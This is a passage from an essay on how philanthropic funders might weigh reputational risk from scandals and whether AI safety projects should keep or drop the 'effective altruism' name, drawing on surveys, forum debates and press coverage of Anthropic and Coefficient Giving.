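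Conditions on a grant can reduce the risk. Suppose independent financial checks and a safeguarding officer would cost $30,000 and halve the 2 percent chance of a scandal. They would save $20,000 in expected harm, which is less than they cost. If they also halved the 0.1 percent chance of a disaster, they would save another $100,000 and easily be worthwhile. So if a funder thinks the risk of disaster is real, it should usually pay for precautions before it considers refusing the grant.

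Conditions that only produce paperwork won't have this effect. *Rethinking Risk* (2026), by the charity finance membership body CFG and the Risk Collaborative, drew on a survey with 309 responses and a series of discussions with charity leaders. It found that 75 percent of grant-funded British charities kept a risk register, compared with 35 percent of other charities, but many of those with a register said it played little part in their decisions. Among 101 respondents with no formal tools, 83 percent still took risk into account. A funder would learn more from asking a grantee what could go wrong, and who would notice first, than from asking for a completed form.

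### Objections to counting reputation

#### False precision

A figure such as $40,000 looks more reliable than the guesses that produced it. Winkelstein and Whelpton point out that most private-sector risk tools depend on measuring risk and return in money, but the results of philanthropy often can't be measured that way.

The uncertainty is large. If p is between 0.5 and 5 percent, the share lost between 0.2 and 3 percent, and the duration between one and four years, the expected harm from an ordinary scandal in the example ranges from $1,000 to $600,000. The high end is twice the grant's surplus.

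A funder can often make a good decision anyway, because it only needs to know which side of the break-even point a grant is on. An investigator who can't say whether p is 1 or 3 percent may still be confident that it is below 15 percent. CFG cites a test from COSO, a widely used risk-management standard, which a tool passes if it improves a decision, speeds up its execution or clarifies what changes when conditions change. The break-even calculation passes this test for most ordinary grants, but fails when the answer depends on a disaster whose probability nobody knows. The funder should then say that it is making a judgment instead of presenting the total as a finding.

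#### Paralysis

Donors may already be too cautious. *Most donors get risk wrong* argues that the reputational and emotional harm from a failed grant often outweighs the financial loss, because the failure is hard to explain to a spouse, a co-founder or the friend who recommended the charity. Adding a line for bad publicity to the estimate could give such a donor another reason to refuse the grant.

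But an estimate can also calm people down by replacing a vague, unlimited fear of headlines with a cost they can compare to the benefit, such as $40,000 against a $300,000 surplus. An honest project that achieves nothing may embarrass its donor, but most of that embarrassment doesn't belong in L, because the failure gives outsiders little reason to distrust other projects. The estimate will help only if the funder also protects its staff from blame, since an investigator who expects to be blamed for every scandal will avoid a 2 percent risk however favorable the calculation is.

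#### Unknown sign

In the argument over Wytham Abbey, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum said that nobody can reliably predict public reactions. A grand building might persuade important guests to take a group seriously or convince them that it wastes money, and opinions can reverse within a few years. If so, a funder might not know whether reputational effects should raise or lower a grant's estimated value.

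When a funder has no idea whether a reputational effect will be good or bad, it should leave the effect out of the estimate. But it usually knows the direction for fraud, harassment or concealed conflicts of interest. Another commenter noted that a conference does good mainly through the reactions of the people who hear about it or attend it, so a funder can't count the reactions it hopes for and dismiss the others as unpredictable. He suggested commissioning a survey before an unusual purchase, because a survey would cost little compared with a manor house.

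#### Rewards for critics

Habryka objected to the sale of Wytham Abbey on the grounds that giving in to critics invites more attacks. That objection applies to any funder that drops unpopular projects. Will Aldred made a similar argument about speech after some tweets mocked a Forum member's posts. He wrote that people who constantly moderate what they say to avoid giving trolls material leave their discussions "forever at the mercy of those most hostile" to their goals.

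The formula can include this cost. Suppose dropping the fellowship avoids $40,000 of expected harm but encourages critics, which raises the chance of a scandal by 1 percentage point at each of five other projects. If each scandal would cost $2 million, dropping the fellowship causes $100,000 of expected harm, so the funder would do better to keep it.

This is a reason for funders to stay steady, but not to ignore critics. A good rule is to reconsider a grant when an attack reveals a new fact about the grantee's conduct, not just when it is louder than expected. The funder should also consider whose behavior is likely to change, since quiet doubts in one Senate office may do more harm than a million views from people who will never apply, give or regulate.

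#### "PR" and reputation

In *“PR” is corrosive; “reputation” is not* (2021), Anna Salamon objects to the way of thinking that such calculations encourage. She distinguishes protecting a reputation, or honor, from managing "PR". People who protect their reputation choose fixed standards and try to be known for keeping them, like a fictional family that always pays its debts. People who manage "PR" try to predict which words or actions might upset others, especially the media, and avoid them. Salamon thinks managing "PR" is driven by imaginary fears and tends to stop people from communicating anything at all.

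A later reviewer of the post agreed that keeping a fixed standard is a limited task, while avoiding all offense is an endless one that requires modeling everyone else's mind. He was less sure that "honor" and "PR" are the best names for the two. He thought that managing PR probably makes many people react to imagined threats, but that readers should treat this as a hypothesis about themselves.

On its face, p × L is PR in Salamon's sense, because it is a forecast of who will be upset and what they will do. Relying on it could also damage the kind of reputation she wants to protect. Habryka asked people to imagine that GiveWell found a sanitation charity better than its top recommendation, but left it off the list because donors find the subject disgusting. GiveWell might raise more money that year, but it would have broken the promise that makes its list useful. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had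 sought the money for Wytham Abbey, thought PR could influence a decision, and even settle a minor one, but should not drive an organization away from its central work.

A funder can follow much of Salamon's advice by applying its fixed standards first. It would refuse grants that require deception, disclose its conflicts of interest, and publish its reasons where it can, without estimating how any of this affects its image. ARC took this approach when it decided to return its FTX grant.

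Fixed standards are less helpful with spillover. Salamon writes about people protecting their own reputations, who can reasonably accept some unfair criticism in exchange for speaking freely. When a funder buys a manor house or backs a provocative conference, much of the criticism may fall on student groups and fellowships that never agreed to accept it. The funder could keep all its own standards and still harm them. To judge whether it might, it has to predict how other people will react, including any unfair reactions.

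## Whether projects should carry the effective altruism name

An AI safety project can try to reduce its exposure to scandals without waiting for a funder to estimate it, and the easiest way is to stop using the words "effective altruism". In a late 2023 Rethink Priorities survey of people in the movement, nearly a third said they had done this while still promoting the movement's projects or ideas. Whether this protects a project depends on what else the project changes.

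### Four separate choices

A project chooses its name, how it describes its aims, whether to name its funders, and whether to keep practical ties to the effective altruism movement. When a scandal happens elsewhere, each of these choices can affect whether people associate the project with the offender, think less of the project, or stop supporting it.

| Choice | How it can limit the harm | What remains |
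|---|---|---|
| Leave effective altruism out of the name | Strangers are less likely to put the project in the offender's category | Donors, staff and history that a reporter can look up |
| Describe the work, such as AI safety research | People have another category for the project, and more to judge it by | Blame directed at AI safety as a whole |
| Publish the funders | Partners who already know about a tie have less reason to withdraw when they read about it | The tie, which is now easier to find |
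| End shared funding, staffing or legal ties | The project really does differ from the offender, and it may also avoid a funding shock or legal claim | Past ties, and people who never notice the change |

A student group could call itself an AI safety group and name Coefficient Giving as its funder on its website. Strangers would think of AI first, and nobody could fairly accuse the group of hiding where its money comes from. If the group kept the grant but removed the donor's name, it would still depend on the donor just as much, and outsiders would find that harder to check.

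Denying a project's ties to effective altruism is riskier than leaving the term out of its name, because people can check a denial, as they did when OpenAI said in 2023 that none of its directors were effective altruists.

### How the public responds to the names

People in the movement argued for years about which name to use, with almost no data. Rethink Priorities proposed to test how the public responds to the alternatives. According to the project's Manifund fundraising page, *Testing responses to “effective altruism”, “longtermism”, “existential risk” etc*, the results might inform whether to stop promoting "effective altruism" and concentrate on other brands or on individual causes. Manifund donors funded part of the work, and Open Philanthropy funded the rest.

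The most relevant of three pilot studies surveyed about 1,200 British adults, with responses weighted to match the population. Respondents read names with short descriptions and rated each on a seven-point scale from "dislike a great deal" to "like a great deal".

| Name shown with a description | Average rating | Probability that a person rates AI safety higher |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 6.00 | |
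| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 | about 51% |
| Effective giving | 5.65 | 61% |
| Longtermism | 4.75 | about 78% |

In the last column, 50 percent means no difference. Effective altruism scored about the same as effective giving, so AI safety probably also led effective altruism by about 61 to 39, a modest advantage. Longtermism did much worse than everything else.

Another study, by Rethink Priorities, helps explain why. It randomly assigned 690 American adults to see only the names, 696 to see only the descriptions, and 710 to see both. Longtermism did badly in all three groups, so people disliked the idea as well as the word. Most of the other unfamiliar names did better when shown with a description, mainly because fewer people gave a neutral answer. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" did fairly well even without one. The study did not include AI safety, so the comparison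 between AI safety and effective altruism comes only from Britain.

The remaining study, of about 1,400 American adults, varied how it described each cause. Half the respondents read that work on AI risk meant making advanced AI safe "through research and regulation", and the other half read about threats that could cause human extinction. People generally liked the causes more when the descriptions were milder, and the difference was largest for digital minds and factory farming. Democrats liked every cause more than Republicans did.

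The results were hard to predict. Rethink Priorities set up six prediction markets on findings it already knew to be statistically significant, and traders got four wrong. They expected effective giving to beat AI safety, and effective altruism to beat global catastrophic risk reduction.

### What a liking score can tell a project

A fellowship can succeed with a name most people don't like, as long as a few hundred capable people apply. Suppose 70 percent of the public likes name A and 60 percent likes name B, but 1 person in 10,000 would apply under name A and 3 in 10,000 under name B. In a population of a million, the less popular name brings in 300 applicants instead of 100.

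In the British study, people liked pandemic preparedness about as much as AI safety, but far fewer wanted to learn more about it. Global catastrophic risk reduction attracted the most interest, with AI safety close behind and longtermism last. Younger respondents rated effective altruism higher than older ones did, so the name may hurt a fellowship's appeal to likely applicants less than the averages suggest.

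The design may also have exaggerated the differences between names, because each British respondent rated several and could compare them, whereas a student usually sees one poster for one group. Rethink Priorities acknowledged that a study of how many people would get involved should show each person only one name.

Public opinion matters more to a policy group, because politicians answer to voters. But the short descriptions did not mention FTX, OpenAI's board or a billionaire donor, and a Senate aide may know about all three. The scores measure a stranger's first impression, so they can help a group choose a headline for its website, but they can't predict how a politician's office will react after it looks up who funds the group.

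Better evidence may exist in private research. Rethink Priorities said that more than 80 percent of its survey team's projects were private commissions, and that its past work included testing names for organizations. One donor to the public studies worried that people would rely on them too heavily, which is reasonable because they were three pilots. The team was planning a more direct comparison of AI and general effective altruism messages as of the project's latest update on Manifund.

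### Student groups that chose AI safety

Some of the shift away from the name began before FTX failed. In June 2022 Open Philanthropy's Claire Zabel advised people recruiting for work on existential risk to talk more about that risk and transformative technology, and less about effective altruism and longtermism.

In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) wrote that AI safety groups were often displacing effective altruism groups on university campuses. He blamed the wider shift away from the movement's name on the FTX collapse and the rapid growth of interest in AI. He said he did not know the details of local groups.

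A new AI safety group that attracts students who would once have joined an effective altruism group is different from an effective altruism group that has changed its name, because it may have different organizers and teach different material. A search found no fellowship or student group that had publicly explained why it dropped the name, so it is unclear how many did so to protect their reputations and how many were following their students' interests.

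### Anthropic's public statements

Anthropic's leaders have rejected the label more openly. In 2025 Daniela Amodei, the company's president, told *Wired* that she did not identify with the terminology and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined early, said she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that it was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has also said he is not a member of the movement.

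The personal ties are close. According to The Standard's *Effective Altruism*, Daniela's husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded GiveWell and was once Dario's roommate. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had "quietly hired" Karnofsky that January to work on safety strategy. Anthropic had not announced the hire, but few companies announce every hire, and Karnofsky had listed the job on LinkedIn.

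Giving What We Can's 10 percent pledge links Anthropic to effective altruism more directly. madata.gr's *Η Anthropic, η «υπόσχεση του 10%» και ο Αποτελεσματικός Αλτρουισμός*, a Greek summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report, puts Dario Amodei at number 43 on the public list of people who took the pledge. At least 50 current and former Anthropic employees, investors and executives had reportedly signed it too. The summary is secondhand, but anyone can check names against the public list.

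The executives' statements could still be true, since a person can take the pledge and marry an effective altruist without adopting the name. But some members of the Effective Altruism Forum thought the *Wired* interview was misleading about how distant the company was from the movement. In a later interview, Daniela Amodei compared her position to sharing some ideas with a political ideology without having a political affiliation. One Forum member found this more accurate than her earlier answer. The later answer is also a better model for other projects, because it explains the overlap instead of leaving critics to discover it.

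Rejecting the label did not protect Anthropic from political attack. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) describes an outside political adviser's memo that circulated in the White House that September. The adviser named both Amodeis among the people who had built the effective altruism network and called their connections "The Anthropic knot". Sources told Curi and Caputo that Trump's allies considered Dario Amodei an easy target because of his politics and his focus on AI safety. Adopting or refusing a label would not have changed either, so the attack is weak evidence about how distancing a project from effective altruism works with a less hostile audience.

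### Why Open Philanthropy changed its name

Open Philanthropy's name never included effective altruism, and its stated reasons for becoming Coefficient Giving did not include leaving that label behind, though it is sometimes mentioned as an organization that did so. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) gives the main reason as its growing work with donors other than Good Ventures, when many outsiders still thought Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were the same organization. People also confused Open Philanthropy with better-known organizations, and some staff felt that "Open" no longer fit. In its early years it had published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, but it could not keep doing so as it grew.

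The leadership team debated the name in February 2025 and would have kept it if nobody had found a better one. A naming agency then proposed "Coefficient", which combines a reference to cooperation with the word "efficient". The renamed organization kept its mission and its partnership with Good Ventures, and one of its funds continued to support effective altruism work related to global catastrophic risks.

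For grantees, how the organization now presents its grants may matter more than the name. Instead of one central database, each fund now has its own page with featured grants and a list of donors who agree to be named. If this makes it harder for outsiders to trace who pays for what, it matters more that grantees disclose their own funding.

Critics still linked Coefficient Giving to effective altruism after it changed its name. Within a year of the change, The Stanford Review described it as the philanthropic organization of the "effective altruist" Dustin Moskovitz.

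### Reasons to leave the name out

For most AI safety projects, "AI safety" is a more accurate label than "effective altruism". People can worry about AI without sharing effective altruism's views on charity, animals or the far future, and a fellowship that trains engineers does not need them to share those views. Leaving out the effective altruism name is misleading only if the program teaches effective altruism or recruits for it.

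A project that carries the effective altruism name may also have to answer for work it has nothing to do with. The memo's author accused the movement of putting shrimp before families and AI systems that might have minds before Americans, and also raised abortion and veganism. A policy researcher visiting a Republican office to discuss testing AI models would rather not have to address those subjects first.

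According to the *Economist* editorial in the Hindustan Times, some opponents of AI safety find it easier to attack the people making the arguments than the arguments. Sharing a name makes such attacks easier still. The name does harm among Democrats as well as Republicans. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that the movement's beliefs were crazy and dangerous. But the donor was equally dismissive of what effective altruists say about AI safety, so a project that dropped the name would still have to defend its work to people like that.

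A project that carries the name can also lose recruits. The survey after FTX's collapse covered people already involved in effective altruism, and 38 percent of respondents were less likely to associate with it publicly.

### When someone finds the ties

Critics of AI safety groups have looked at more than the groups' names. The Stanford Review connected the nonprofit Guidelight to effective altruism by citing where Steven Adler, one of Guidelight's leaders, had once worked and a political donation he had made. Guidelight could not have avoided this by changing its name.

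Friends of a project can also reveal its ties. Irreplaceable, the protest campaign that names no donors, launched on August 28, 2026. According to Protos, the founder of an AI safety fellowship had told the effective altruism community the day before that the campaign originated at the Center for AI Safety. The campaign's silence hid the connection from students who might join its protests, but a journalist still found it.

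If a project doesn't mention a tie to effective altruism, critics who find it can call it a secret even when it was already public. Orlowski (2026), in *The cult that wants to give human rights to robots*, claimed that a newspaper profile of Askell had exposed effective altruist influence that was "kept well hidden". That is an exaggeration, because Fortune had reported Karnofsky's hiring and his ties to the movement a year earlier. After Anthropic went public in November 2026, Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, divided the company's newly rich employees into open effective altruists, those "hiding in plain sight", and those who were at least curious about the movement. Under this scheme, an employee who says she isn't an effective altruist may still be suspected of hiding it or of being curious about the movement.

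These writers were already hostile, and openness would not have won them over. Openness has more effect on undecided people who deal with a project directly. An official who first learns about a fellowship's main donor from a hostile article may be more likely to believe the charge that AI safety is a closed network.

### Who is left with the name

A project that drops the name may protect itself but harm the projects that keep it. Suppose 100 organizations use a label and two of them are disgraced. If 60 of the others stop using it, the disgraced share rises from 2 percent to 5 percent, although nobody has behaved any worse. People who look up the movement will find fewer good examples, and the remaining organizations will have a stronger reason to drop the label too.

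This does harm the movement, but that gives most AI safety projects little reason to adopt the label. A fellowship that has never taught effective altruism has no obligation to use its own reputation to help the movement. The argument applies better to experienced people who agree with the movement's ideas and owe part of their careers to it, but avoid mentioning it in public.

MacAskill, who co-founded effective altruism, argued that after FTX the movement's core organizations adopted a "PR mentality", judging communications by their effect on the brand instead of asking which ideas were true and important. He thought this had failed even as brand management, because public discussion withered and more people concluded that the movement was fading. He also feared that people who worry about their image stop looking for the truth and so choose the wrong problems to work on.

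He wanted established figures to post, give interviews and "own their EA affiliation". He reasoned that the movement would be controversial whatever it did, so a little more controversy would do little harm. By then the movement had angered the left over its billionaires, the right over a California AI safety bill, and the technology industry over Sam Altman's dismissal. He still thought people should consider how readers might react to a phrase.

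His reasoning applies better to the movement than to a little-known project. An organization with effective altruism in its name can't avoid the controversy, but a new AI policy group can, at least at first. He was also writing eleven months before the Trump administration turned against the movement, and a project can lose contracts and meetings as well as goodwill when a government is hostile to it. He based his claim that brand management had failed on impressions, and participation in the Centre for Effective Altruism's programs was growing again in 2025.

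A LessWrong reply, *Variously Effective Altruism*, disputes his explanation for the controversy. It calls the brand "toxic" and attributes this mainly to how effective altruists behave, including making people who don't share their priorities feel like bad people. It also dates the concern with public relations to well before FTX. If behavior is the main cause, changing the name or using it more confidently wouldn't help much unless the behavior changed too.

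The Centre for Effective Altruism has kept the name and worked on explaining it better. Its head, Zachary Robinson, told AFP in November 2026 that some of the movement's ideas were strange enough for people to misunderstand, and that it could explain them better. He saw the new scrutiny as a chance to open up rather than retreat, because people were curious. The Centre has also tested its wording. In two experiments with 1,453 and 1,006 American adults, taglines about "doing good better" did worse than alternatives such as "doing the most good". Rethink Priorities says its framing research influenced the Centre's new introductory webpage.

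Keeping the name makes sense for an organization whose purpose is to support effective altruism, such as the Centre, because it could not hide the name without hiding its purpose. A technical fellowship can explain its purpose without the name, so it can leave the name out and still accept Robinson's advice about openness.

### What applicants should know

Applicants have a stronger claim than the general public to know that a project is close to effective altruism, because a fellowship may appear on their resumes for decades. The candidate who hesitated to apply to the Centre knew what she was applying to. Someone who joins an AI safety fellowship without knowing about its closeness to effective altruism can't weigh the association, and may first hear about it in an interview for a government job. The risk is greatest for policy fellows, because reporters have already published their names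 and funders.

A fellowship could state on its application page who funds it, how it is connected to effective altruism, and whether it expects fellows to share any of the movement's views. For many programs the last answer would be no, which could reassure people who are put off by what they have read about the movement. Some people might still decide not to apply, but they would decide before leaving a job or moving to Berkeley.
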